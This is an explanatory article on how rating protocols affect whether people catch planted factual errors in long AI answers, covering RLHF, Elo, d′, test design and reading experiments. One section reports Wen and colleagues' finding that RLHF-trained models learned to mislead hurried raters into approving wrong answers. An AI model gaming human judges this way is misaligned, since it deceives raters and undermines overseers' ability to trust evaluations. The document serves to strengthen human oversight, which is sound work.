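# Rating protocols that raise detection of planted errors in long answers

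## What detection of a planted error means and how it is scored

Planted-error detection measures how well people notice false statements in long AI-written answers. An experimenter deliberately inserts a mistake into an answer, gives the answer to raters and counts how many of them report the mistake. Because the experimenter knows what is wrong and where, a miss is easy to recognise. With an ordinary answer, someone must first work out which statements are false.

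### How ratings reach the model

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use raters' judgments to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge model outputs, often by picking the better of two answers to the same question. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgments by giving each answer a numerical score, and adjust the language model until its answers score higher. No person needs to read the answers during that adjustment, so whatever the raters overlooked carries through. Developers can't count on the reward model to make up for it either. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, placed single errors at different points in long responses and found that reward models' accuracy varied with the error's position.

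Ratings also decide which model counts as better. Many leaderboards use the Elo system from chess, which Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, set out for language models. If models A and B hold ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A in a comparison is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the rater's vote, A's rating changes by K·(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, E_A is A's expected score, and K is usually 32. If two models have equal ratings and the rater votes for an answer that contains a false date, the model that wrote that answer gains 16 points and the other loses 16.

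Developers can check results in mathematics and programming automatically, without raters. But according to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), there is no reliable automatic way to verify long factual answers, and human verification is slow and expensive. Raters therefore rely on impressions. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) took an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, and sometimes rewarded the fluency and apparent completeness that let errors go unnoticed. Even with their expertise, physicians have missed most of the errors planted in drafted messages.

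Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what training on such judgments can do. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person in a hurry approves it, and the reward model's estimate of that approval, which is what training raises. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave raters three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program. After training, the share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. In programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

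Wen and colleagues call the approval of a wrong answer a false positive. In error detection it counts as a miss, so detection in programming fell from about 70% to 52%. The raters kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on the passages and writing slightly more test cases for the programs. A model trained on true correctness misled them far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the drop. The percentages do not apply to current chatbots, because the study used small models from 2024 and the raters judged whether a final answer was right instead of looking for a false sentence.

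### The basic terms

A *planted error* is a mistake that an experimenter deliberately puts into a text, so its location is known. A *rating protocol* is everything that determines how a rater works: the instructions, the questions, the unit to judge, the time, the tools and the rule for combining several raters' judgments. The most common protocol asks for a *holistic rating*, which is one overall score or preference for a whole answer.

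The *detection rate*, or hit rate, is the share of planted errors, or of answers containing one, that raters report. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct statements, or of clean answers, that raters report as wrong. To measure the false alarm rate, an experimenter needs text without planted errors, ideally a *clean twin*, which is the same answer without the planted error.

Both the detection rate and the false-report rate depend on the unit being scored. If raters wrongly report 3% of correct statements, and those mistakes are independent, they will make at least one false report in about 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰) of error-free answers containing 30 statements. For detection, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, planted errors in Japanese newspaper articles and had GPT-5.4 look for them. The model found 46.1% when asked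 to pick out sentences and 38.8% when asked to mark words.

*Agreement* is how often raters give the same label. Raw percentages flatter it, because two people who rarely flag anything will mostly agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected if each rater flagged at random but at the same overall rate. If two raters each flag 10 of 100 answers, with two flagged by both, they agree on 84 answers. The agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. Wu and Aji found a kappa of 0.08 between crowd workers and experts, and 0.51 between two language models. Neither figure measures detection, because raters who miss the same false sentence count as agreeing about it.

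### Why more reports can mean no more skill

A rater who marks every answer as wrong detects every planted error, so the detection rate alone cannot show that a protocol is better. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, addresses this problem. It assumes that each statement produces some amount of suspicion in the rater, and that the rater reports the statement when suspicion passes a threshold. False statements produce more suspicion on average, but the distributions for true and false statements overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, without making the rater any better at telling true statements from false ones.

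The distance between the two distributions, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the rater reports true and false statements as errors at the same rate. The figures below are invented.

| Protocol | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ |
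|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 40% | 10% | −0.25 | −1.28 | 1.03 |
| New instructions | 60% | 23% | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.99 |
| A real gain in skill | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 |

The new instructions raise detection by half. In a batch of 1,000 statements of which 20 are false, raters now catch 12 errors instead of 8, but they also wrongly flag about 225 correct statements instead of 98. Their d′ falls slightly, from 1.03 to 0.99, so they are no better at telling true from false, only readier to object. An experimenter who counted only hits would miss this and call the instructions a success.

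The new instructions seem better when scored by hits minus false alarms, which rises from 30 points to 37. On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, the share of correct verdicts also rises, from 65% to 68.5%. But both measures shift with the threshold even when skill stays the same, so d′ is preferable. d′ assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for true and false statements, and where that fails, it can shift with the threshold too. A lower threshold may still be worthwhile if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. However, this changes the trade-off between the two errors, and a developer could perhaps get the same change by telling raters to be stricter.

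The same pattern appears in real data. In *MEDEC* (2024), a collection of clinical notes with planted medical errors, OpenAI's o1-preview flagged 96.6% of the notes with a wrong diagnosis, while two doctors flagged 83.3% and 72.3%. But across all notes, including those without errors, the model correctly judged whether a note contained an error 67.5% of the time, compared with 79.6% and 71.6% for the doctors, because it reported errors in many notes that had none.

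In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 language models on pairs of notes, one with a planted error and one without. The small model Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the flawed notes and 92.8% of the clean ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. UltraMedical 70B, a medical model, flagged only 47.0% of the flawed notes but 26.5% of the clean ones, for a d′ of about 0.55. It was better at telling flawed notes from clean ones, even though it detected half as many errors. Zhang and Beheshti also tried a prompt telling the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous, but this mostly moved the threshold for flagging an error. On at least one test set, seven of the 15 models went from flagging too much to flagging too little, and at least 13 still did worse than coin-flipping at getting both notes of a pair right.

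Hits and false alarms that rise together suggest a change in the readiness to respond, while hits that fall as false alarms rise suggest a loss of discrimination. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) applies this diagnostic to a different task. A protocol change should ideally produce more hits without more false alarms.

### Flagging, locating and explaining

Detecting a planted error can mean flagging that the answer contains an error, locating the wrong sentence, or explaining what is wrong with it, for instance by supplying the correction. *MEDEC* scores all three, and the scores can differ widely. On notes from University of Washington hospitals, one doctor gave the right verdict 76.0% of the time but gave both the right verdict and the right sentence only 41.8% of the time. In about a third of the notes, this doctor correctly said that there was an error but failed to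 locate it, and a test that counts only flags would score these as detections.

Citing the erroneous sentence is better evidence of detection than flagging the note as a whole, but it also has to be checked against the same note without the error. Zhang and Beheshti examined pairs in which a model had flagged both notes. On one test set, the model had cited the erroneous sentence in 70% of cases on average, but in 38% it had also cited the matching sentence in the clean note as an error. Some sentences, such as diagnoses, are obvious places to look for an error, and models sometimes cite them even when they are correct.

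Asking raters to explain the error removes most of the doubt about whether they found the planted one, but explanations are hard to score. *MEDEC* compares written corrections with a reference by overlap in wording and meaning, and its two doctors scored 0.45 and 0.71. Part of that difference may come from style, since the doctor who scored 0.45 wrote longer corrections. Automatic scoring can also undervalue a synonym, such as "X-linked agammaglobulinemia" where the reference has "Bruton agammaglobulinemia". Having a person check whether the rater named the right error avoids this but takes more work.

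A lower score for the flawed answer is the weakest evidence that a rater detected the error, because the rater may have marked the answer down for awkward wording or thin content. A rater may also notice an error without lowering the score. In Wu and Aji's study, raters chose a winner or a tie and never marked errors, and crowd raters barely penalised even major factual errors. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them and given more weight to something else. GPT-4, acting as a judge in the same study, sometimes detected major errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one. When a rater marks where the error is, it is clear that they noticed it.

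### Three kinds of evidence

Every detection figure should be labeled with the kind of experiment that produced it, because the studies differ in what they can show about people rating long AI answers.

The most direct studies plant errors in long answers and vary the protocol that human raters follow. Wu and Aji did this, comparing a single overall verdict with separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. Few others have, and Wu and Aji's raters stated preferences rather than reporting errors.

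More studies use natural errors, which models make unprompted, and judge raters against a fuller reference. Wen and colleagues took their correct answers from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, and judged programs by running an average of 34 tests per problem. These errors are realistic, but the reference has to be correct and complete, because a rater who finds a mistake missing from it is scored as raising a false alarm.

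A third body of work plants errors in other documents: scientific manuscripts, software specifications, stories, or the clinical notes in *MEDEC*. The experimenter controls the error and can observe experienced readers, but the task may be easier or harder than rating a chatbot's answer. Each error planted in *MEDEC*'s hospital notes had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader could catch it using the note alone, whereas a false date in a chatbot's answer may not contradict anything else in the answer.

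Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 52.0% on Iwamoto and colleagues' planted errors and 16.9% on real errors from the newspaper's published corrections. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, found that wrong answers a model had produced naturally were harder for reward models to reject than sets that included answers written under an instruction to make subtle mistakes. Both results concern machines, and people may differ. Still, they are a reason to trust a detection rate on planted errors less than the difference between two protocols' rates on the same errors. Even that difference can mislead if one protocol tells raters to look for exactly the kind of mistake the experimenter planted.

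## Building a planted-error test that can compare two protocols

To compare two rating protocols, an experimenter gives the same flawed answers to two groups of raters and changes only the protocol. The steps, in order, are to choose answers and check them for natural errors, write the planted errors, verify each one, keep a clean copy of every answer, assign raters to protocols at random, and settle the scoring rule before rating begins. A mistake at any step can create a false difference between the protocols or hide a real one.

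Two studies describe most of these steps in detail. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. Both studies tested AI reviewers, so their designs are useful here, but their results are weak evidence of how people rate.

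### Choosing the answers and checking them

The answers should come from a real model responding to the kind of question that raters normally see. Someone has to check every statement, because models make plenty of mistakes of their own. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B tasks designed to trip them up, and experts found errors in about 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama's. Current models would do better, but checking is still slow. In that study, fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent 90 hours on 900 responses, which were mostly no longer than a paragraph.

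Some questions are unsuitable no matter how carefully someone checks the answers. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of whether a summary includes the important content of its source. People can't settle that objectively, so a rater who objects to the summary is neither right nor wrong.

If natural errors remain in the answers, the experimenter will count correct reports of them as false alarms. Suppose raters catch 60% of planted errors and flag 20% of the supposedly clean answers, but half of those flags point to real mistakes that the experimenter overlooked. The measured d′ is 1.09, when it should be about 1.53. The better protocol's d′ is underestimated more, because its raters find more of the overlooked mistakes and so seem to raise more false alarms.

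Zubeldia and colleagues left their preprints unchecked and afterwards sorted the reviewers' complaints into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases. This was much harder than judging whether a reviewer had found a planted error. Correlations between the language-model judges' verdicts were 0.90 to 0.93 for planted errors, but only 0.32 to 0.58 for general complaints about the clean copies. It is therefore better to check the answers first and keep the later review as a backup. If raters still find a natural error, the experimenter can drop that statement from both groups' scores.

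Kamoi and colleagues object to using artificial mistakes at all because, they argue, such mistakes cannot test error detection in realistic settings. Natural errors seem harder to find, at least for machines. Including a separate set of answers with known natural errors can partly meet this objection by showing whether the protocol that does better on planted errors also does better on natural ones.

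### Writing errors of known type and severity

A protocol may help with one type of error and do nothing for another, so the experimenter needs to record what each planted error is. Three of Alharbi's types carry over easily to chatbot answers:

- **Altered number.** A paper reports a 2.25-fold speed-up, and the edited introduction gives 2.5-fold.
- **Overstated claim.** A method that "performs comparably" to earlier ones now surpasses all of them.
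- **Reversed trend.** Accuracy that improves with the depth of a network now gets worse.

The overstated claim is the hardest error to score, because people can reasonably disagree about how much better a method has to be before "comparable" is wrong. They have less room to disagree about an altered number.

Severity is a separate choice. Zubeldia and colleagues graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. Among their numerical errors, a subtle one changed the upper end of a range in the abstract from 0.34 to 0.35 while the body kept 0.34. A clear one swapped digits, turning −1.5 into −5.1. A blatant one added percentages that summed to 115%. The grades are comparable only within a type of error, so a subtle numerical error may be easier to find than a clear error in describing a cited paper. Their scale also includes errors that aren't factual, such as a subtle "general issue" in which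 "affect" was written for "effect". A test of factual accuracy should leave these out.

Planted errors that are too obvious make the test useless for comparing protocols. If 95% of raters catch an error under the old protocol, the new one can improve detection by at most five percentage points. Obvious errors also reveal that someone has tampered with the answers, which puts raters on guard for the rest of the session. Errors that almost nobody catches are just as uninformative. The experimenter can identify both kinds in a small pilot with other raters, then keep the errors that some people catch and others miss.

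With human raters, planting one error per answer is safer, because someone who has found a mistake may stop looking or start to distrust everything else in the answer. Zubeldia and colleagues made three flawed copies of each paper and put four errors in each copy, one of each type, with severities assigned at random. They worried that a blatant error might draw attention away from a subtle one. Detection did not depend measurably on how severe the neighbouring errors were, but they could not tell whether the presence of other errors mattered, because that would have required copies with a single error.

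### Verifying that each error is false, plausible and stands alone

An edit meant to make a sentence false doesn't always do so. In the newspaper study described earlier, Iwamoto and colleagues had a program replace words and numbers in articles, then sorted the results by hand into five grades.

| Grade | What it takes to notice the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Nothing to notice: the text is still true | "The Americas" becomes "North America" in a list of a company's markets |
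| N2 | The wording alone gives it away | A financial period runs from April to April |
| D1 | The surrounding text | A chain "decreased" from 306 stores to 693 |
| D2 | The surrounding text and outside knowledge | Donald Trump's longtime private banker becomes Barack Obama's |
| D3 | Hard to notice even with outside knowledge | 24% becomes 31% in a comparison of the EU and the US |

Their test set had 1,100 altered texts. They put 30 cases in N1 and 75 in N2, even though a language model had already screened some categories for replacements that kept the original meaning. Most of the rest were D2.

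In an N1 case, a rater who correctly accepts a true sentence is scored as having missed an error. Zubeldia and colleagues' catalogue seems to contain similar cases. One edit shortened "the Schechter-like parametric model" to "the parametric model", which is vaguer but still true. Another lowered a count of galaxies in a table from 47,279 to 47,269. The evidence given for the error was the abstract's total of about 290,000, but a change of ten is too small to show in a rounded total. Their validation program confirmed that the replaced text occurred only once, that the edit changed it, that the citations were intact and that the document still compiled, but none of these checks shows that the new sentence is false. Someone who did not write the error should check that by comparing the sentence with a reliable source.

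If a planted error is clumsily edited into an answer, a rater may notice the editing and get credit for noticing a factual error. One precaution is to make a harmless edit of similar size in the version without the error, such as replacing a word with a true synonym. If raters flag those edits as well, they are reacting to the editing.

The difference between D1 and D2 depends largely on how many mentions of a fact the experimenter changes. Alharbi changed one mention and kept the contradicting evidence elsewhere, so that a careful reader could find the error in the paper itself. Iwamoto and colleagues changed every mention of the replaced word, so that the article stayed consistent and the reader more often needed outside knowledge. Removing every trace of a fact is hard because other sentences may imply it. The choice can determine which protocol detects more errors, since extra reading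 time should help raters find contradictions inside an answer, while access to search should help them find a false date that nothing else in the answer contradicts. A fair test includes both kinds of error and reports the results separately.

An error's grade also depends on the tools raters have. A wrong percentage may be D3 for someone working from memory and easy for someone who can look up the original report, so the experimenter should grade each error under the conditions of both protocols. If no rater in either group could find out that a statement is false, their responses to it reflect only guessing.

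Finally, a planted error should not conflict with other sentences in the answer. If the experimenter changes a scientist's year of birth from 1920 to 1930, a sentence giving her age at death may no longer match. A rater who flags the age has noticed the problem but marked a different sentence. The simplest solution is to choose another error. Otherwise, the scoring rule has to list every sentence where a flag counts as detecting the error.

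### Making clean twins and assigning raters

The test should include a flawed and a clean version of each answer, but no rater should see both, since comparing them would expose the planted error. With 20 answers, half the raters under each protocol can read the flawed versions of answers 1 to 10 and the clean versions of answers 11 to 20, while the other half read the opposite versions. Each answer then provides data on both hits and false alarms, and differences in topic or difficulty affect both protocols equally.

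Each rater should normally use only one protocol, because someone who has spent an hour checking dates will probably keep checking them after the instruction is removed. Alharbi could run the same models on the same papers under every condition because a language model starts each review with no memory of the last. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but if the new protocol is tedious and careless raters quit, the remaining raters may look more skilled because of who left. The experimenter should report how many people dropped out of each group and count unfinished work in the same way for both.

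Raters can also learn the pattern of the test. If every flawed answer contained exactly four errors, one of each type, as in Zubeldia and colleagues' copies, a rater who noticed this would know to look for a fourth error after finding three. Varying the position and type of the errors makes the pattern harder to learn, as does mixing in clean answers in no regular order.

A protocol can reveal where the planted errors are. One of Alharbi's prompts told the models to check numbers in the abstract against the results, and descriptions of figures against the figures, which were among the places where errors had been planted. Detection rose, but some of the gain may come from this match and might not extend to other mistakes. An experimenter can test this by also planting kinds of errors that neither protocol mentions. If the new protocol helps only with the kinds it mentions, it has directed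 raters' attention to those errors but hasn't made them better at finding errors in general.

### Fixing the scoring rule before rating starts

Alharbi counted an error as detected only if the review identified its location and nature, with a quotation as evidence. A language model applied the rule, and its verdicts matched human verdicts in 92.1% of the 63 cases checked. Zubeldia and colleagues used a majority vote of three language models and had one of them judge uncertain cases again with the full paper. They compared the result with a human's verdicts for only one paper.

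For human raters, the scoring rule must specify in advance how to score a vague comment such as "some figures look off", or a flag on the right sentence for the wrong reason. An experimenter who decides these cases after seeing the results can easily favour the protocol they expected to win. Whoever scores the reports should not know which protocol produced them.

Both groups also need the same opportunity to report an error. If one protocol asks for a verdict on every sentence and the other for a single overall score, the first will produce more reports even when raters noticed the same things. But asking the second group to mark errors as they read would turn its protocol into a search for errors. One solution is to have everyone submit their ratings, then ask them to mark any statement they had thought was false, with the answer still in view but the ratings locked. This should come after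 the last answer, or the question will change how people read the next one. The delay makes the reports somewhat less accurate because people forget, and the question may prompt some of them to search again.

The rule must also specify the denominator of the false alarm rate. Zubeldia and colleagues divided the false complaints about clean papers by all complaints about clean papers. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the machine-learning papers with a longer prompt, its false complaints fell from 12 to 9, but its total complaints fell from 131 to 69, so its false positive rate rose from 9% to 13%. False complaints per clean paper fell from 0.8 to 0.6. A protocol that discourages trivial but valid complaints would look worse when false complaints are divided by all complaints, and better when they are counted per clean paper. For d′, the denominator has to be the clean material.

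### How common the errors should be

Test designers often plant errors in half the answers, because this gives the most information about hits and false alarms for a given number of readings. But people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when they reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%.

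According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), earlier studies consistently attribute the rise in misses when targets are rare mainly to a change in threshold. People demand more evidence before reporting a target, which usually also reduces false alarms, while d′ changes little. A leading account adds that people also stop searching sooner. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses were hasty responses. People knew that a target had been present and caught the mistake when they could correct their last answer. Raters who can revise their answers may therefore be less affected by rarity.

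The effect of rarity also depends on feedback. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) examined why people in some experiments show the opposite effect, becoming more willing to call something a target when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues summarise the research as showing that people who learn whether each judgment was right become more cautious, while those who get no feedback may become more willing to report a target. In searches for road hazards and for abnormal blood cells, withholding feedback removed the extra caution without reliably reversing it. Raters who never learn which errors they missed may therefore be less affected by rarity than the baggage figures suggest.

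The closest replication with text, *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, used feeds of mostly true or mostly false news headlines. Participants made more and faster errors on whichever kind was less common, so those who had seen mostly true headlines were more likely to accept a false one. The result held in a second experiment that paid participants for accuracy. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd found something similar in 122 children aged four to seven, who gathered more evidence before judging a new claim if more of the earlier statements had been false. However, a headline takes seconds to judge, and none of these experiments varied how often long AI answers contained errors.

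If errors are rarer in ordinary work, a test with half its answers flawed therefore probably overstates how many errors raters would catch there. It may also misstate the difference between protocols. For example, telling raters to expect mistakes could help a good deal when mistakes are rare, yet add little in a test where raters see so many that they already expect them.

Prevalence also depends on the unit that raters judge. Suppose every answer has 30 statements, and half the answers contain one false statement each. Then half the items are flawed for a rater who judges whole answers, but only one in 60 (1.7%) for a rater who judges each statement. The same material therefore leads raters to expect errors at different rates under the two protocols, which may partly explain a difference in hits.

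An experimenter could run both protocols at 50% error prevalence and again at 10%, and check whether the same one performs better both times. Adding extra planted errors to keep raters alert can also raise false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and the bursts raised false alarms too.

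### How many judgments the comparison needs

Suppose raters detect 30% of planted errors under the old protocol, and the experimenter wants to be able to recognise a rise to 45%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real, with a 5% chance of a false positive if it isn't. The number of independent judgments of flawed answers needed under each protocol is

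n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.45 and p̄ is their average, 0.375. The result is about 163 per protocol.

Judgments by the same rater are correlated, because careful raters tend to catch more errors than careless ones. If each rater judges m flawed answers and the correlation between two judgments by the same rater is ρ, the experimenter must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, which raises n from 163 to about 310.

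| Flawed answers per rater | Multiplier | Judgments per protocol | Raters per protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 163 | 163 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 229 | 46 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 310 | 31 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 473 | 24 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 799 | 20 |

Giving each rater more answers soon brings little benefit. Going from 10 to 40 answers quadruples each person's work but reduces the number of raters needed by only 11. Rare errors also add work, because if only 10% of the answers are flawed, each of the 31 raters has to read 100 answers to see ten flawed ones.

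These figures cover only hits. Raters could also go from 30% to 45% detection by lowering their threshold for reporting an error, with no gain in skill. If the old protocol has a false alarm rate of 10%, false alarms would then rise to about 19%. Detecting that rise with the same power takes about 240 independent judgments of clean answers per protocol, or 456 with the multiplier of 1.9. If each rater reads ten clean answers, that requires 46 raters per protocol, so 31 would be too few. The requirement may be higher, since some people object far more readily than others, which would push the correlation for false alarms above 0.1.

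More raters can't make up for a small set of errors. If everyone reads the same 20, the result may depend on a few that suit one protocol. Alharbi's analysis allowed for this by grouping repeated judgments of the same error, and Zubeldia and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole papers. A human test can do the same, and its results will generalise better if the raters cover 100 different errors rather than 20.

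## Telling raters to look for errors: instructions, checklists and training

The easiest way to change a rating protocol is to rewrite its instructions. Developers can warn raters that some answers contain mistakes, tell them to check every fact, give them a checklist of error types, or train them and give feedback on what they missed. These are all ways of asking raters to look harder, but they should affect raters differently.

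A general warning raises raters' expectation of finding a mistake but gives them nothing extra to do. An instruction to check every fact requires them to decide whether each statement is true and mark it if it isn't, which should prompt them to recall what they know as they read. A checklist lists kinds of mistake they might not have thought of, such as a reversed trend or a reference that doesn't support the claim. Training with feedback lets them practise on texts whose errors the trainer knows, which could teach them what errors look like and how suspicious they should be before they report one.

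Researchers have tested instructions, checklists and training on people reading stories, trivia questions, scientific manuscripts and software specifications that contained known errors. None of the experiments below used AI answers, so the direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over to people rating chatbot answers.

### Why readers miss errors they could correct

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even if they know that the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, or more generally a semantic illusion. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981, with four such questions. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants in that experiment answered as if the question contained no error 52.3% of the time, although they had the relevant knowledge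 and the experimenters had told them that some questions might be unanswerable. On the Moses question alone, 80% missed the error, according to an article in The Conversation.

The Moses illusion works only if the wrong name is close to the right one, and it disappeared when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon. The leading explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. Moses fits well enough because he, like Noah, is a biblical figure. Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing Things That Are Not True*, point out that accepting close matches is sensible in conversation because people often make small mistakes when they speak. The same habit could lead a rater to accept a chatbot's answer that names the wrong physicist from the same decade.

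*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes earlier experiments that count against three other explanations. Participants found it easier to answer the gist of a question than to catch the distortion, but the reverse would be expected if they noticed the wrong name and politely ignored it. They spent at least as long on the wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it, which suggests that they weren't skimming over it. When they studied the facts shortly beforehand, they answered faster and knew more but caught no more errors, which suggests that slow recall wasn't the cause either.

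A rater who misses a false name may therefore have read it carefully and known the right one. Telling that rater to read attentively, or hiring someone who knows more trivia, might not help much. Specialist knowledge does seem to matter. Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested people on errors in their own field in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, and Speckmann and Unkelbach cite this as evidence that expertise weakens the illusion. But the rater mainly has to compare the statement with what they already know, which people often don't do in ordinary reading.

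Constantly reminding people that a question may be flawed isn't enough to make them check for errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. Every question included a "can't say" option, which the instructions described as the right choice for an unanswerable question. The students still answered 49% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the sound ones. Ignorance accounts for part of this, since a separate group of students knew the relevant fact only about 70% of the time. In two later experiments, participants could win or lose money on their answers, but their tendency to miss distortions shrank only slightly. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy may therefore help less than hoped.

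### Warnings without a task

In another group of experiments, researchers plant false facts in stories. For example, a character might mention in passing that St. Petersburg is the capital of Russia. Readers later take a general-knowledge test, and the researchers count how often they answer with the story's error.

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, used this method to test warnings. Students who received a warning gave fewer of the stories' errors as answers, but they also made fewer errors on questions that had nothing to do with the stories. The warning had made them more cautious in general without reducing their reliance on the stories. To test whether warned readers were too busy following the story to check it, Marsh and Fazio gave everyone a warning and wrote the stories at either a sixth-grade or a twelfth-grade reading level. Readers of the easier stories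 should have had more attention left for checking, but they repeated just as many errors.

Readers relied on the errors less only when they had to press a key each time they detected one, and they still repeated some. In her summary of the experiments, Dreyer (2013) notes that readers later repeated 5% of even the errors they had acknowledged while reading. Marsh and Fazio conclude that readers don't check fiction spontaneously but can do so if they are reminded repeatedly.

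The reminder has to make raters decide whether a claim is true. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) printed some phrases in red to show readers which claims to evaluate, so they did not have to search for them. The red print made readers more likely to repeat the errors later, even errors that contradicted well-known facts. A plausible reason is that the colour made the phrases easier to remember but did not require readers to decide whether they were true.

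Marsh and Yang describe a related experiment by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, who asked people to act as judges and read crime reports. The readers were told that red text was false, but those who had to do a second task at the same time still recommended longer sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse. A rater who has to score tone, completeness and helpfulness while checking for errors may be in a similar position.

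These story experiments measure what people believe afterwards, which is only indirect evidence of detection. A reader can notice an error and later repeat it, or miss it and still answer the test question correctly. People also read stories for pleasure, whereas raters know that their job is to judge. Raters may therefore check for some errors without a warning, in which case a warning would help even less.

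### Telling readers to check every fact

In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) gave readers a checking task and recorded which errors they marked. The text was a 19-page story whose characters discuss 16 everyday topics, such as whether seat belts save lives. Each reader saw about half the claims in a true version and the rest in a false one. Afterwards, readers judged whether statements about the same topics were true in real life.

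The 28 students who simply read the story misjudged an average of 29% of the statements after reading a false claim and 15% after reading a true one. Another 28 students, who read an unrelated story, misjudged 14%. Readers were misled by the false claims but learned little new from the true ones.

In the main experiment, Rapp and colleagues randomly assigned 96 students to three groups of 32. One group just read, another highlighted any statement they believed was inaccurate or problematic, and the third corrected such statements in pencil.

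| Instruction | False claims marked, of 8 | Wrong judgments after false claims | Wrong judgments after true claims | Reading time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Not measured | 19.5% | 9.4% | 19:41 |
| Highlight errors | 4.91 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 22:53 |
| Correct errors | 5.66 | 8.6% | 10.2% | 24:08 |

Correcting the text more than halved the wrong judgments after false claims and took 23% longer. Highlighting took 16% longer and helped less, although the two groups did not differ reliably in how many errors they marked. Extra reading time alone doesn't explain the benefit, which remained after Rapp and colleagues adjusted for it.

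The benefit was largely confined to the errors that readers marked. Readers who corrected the text later misjudged 4% of the claims they had marked and 27% of those they had missed. The second rate was no better than that of the group that only read. Rapp and colleagues take this to mean that a critical attitude is not enough unless the reader acts on it. But people mark the errors they know most about, and they would probably have judged those topics well anyway. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is therefore better evidence that the instruction helped than the comparison between marked and missed claims.

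Even with the instruction, readers missed many false claims about common knowledge. Those who corrected the text caught 71% of the false claims, and those who highlighted caught 61%. By comparison, when Rapp and colleagues showed 30 other students the true and false versions side by side, the students picked the true one 92% of the time. The experiment cannot measure how much the instruction raised the detection rate, because the group that only read had no chance to report errors.

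In an earlier version of the task, the characters also gave reasons for their claims. One said that brushing your teeth causes gum disease, cited a newspaper article and explained that people scrub too hard. Readers asked to correct that version caught only 4.25 of the eight false claims (53%). Rapp and colleagues removed the supporting sentences for the main experiment, and detection rose to 71%. Different students took part and the coding of marks changed slightly, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, explanations may make false claims harder to catch, and chatbots usually explain their claims.

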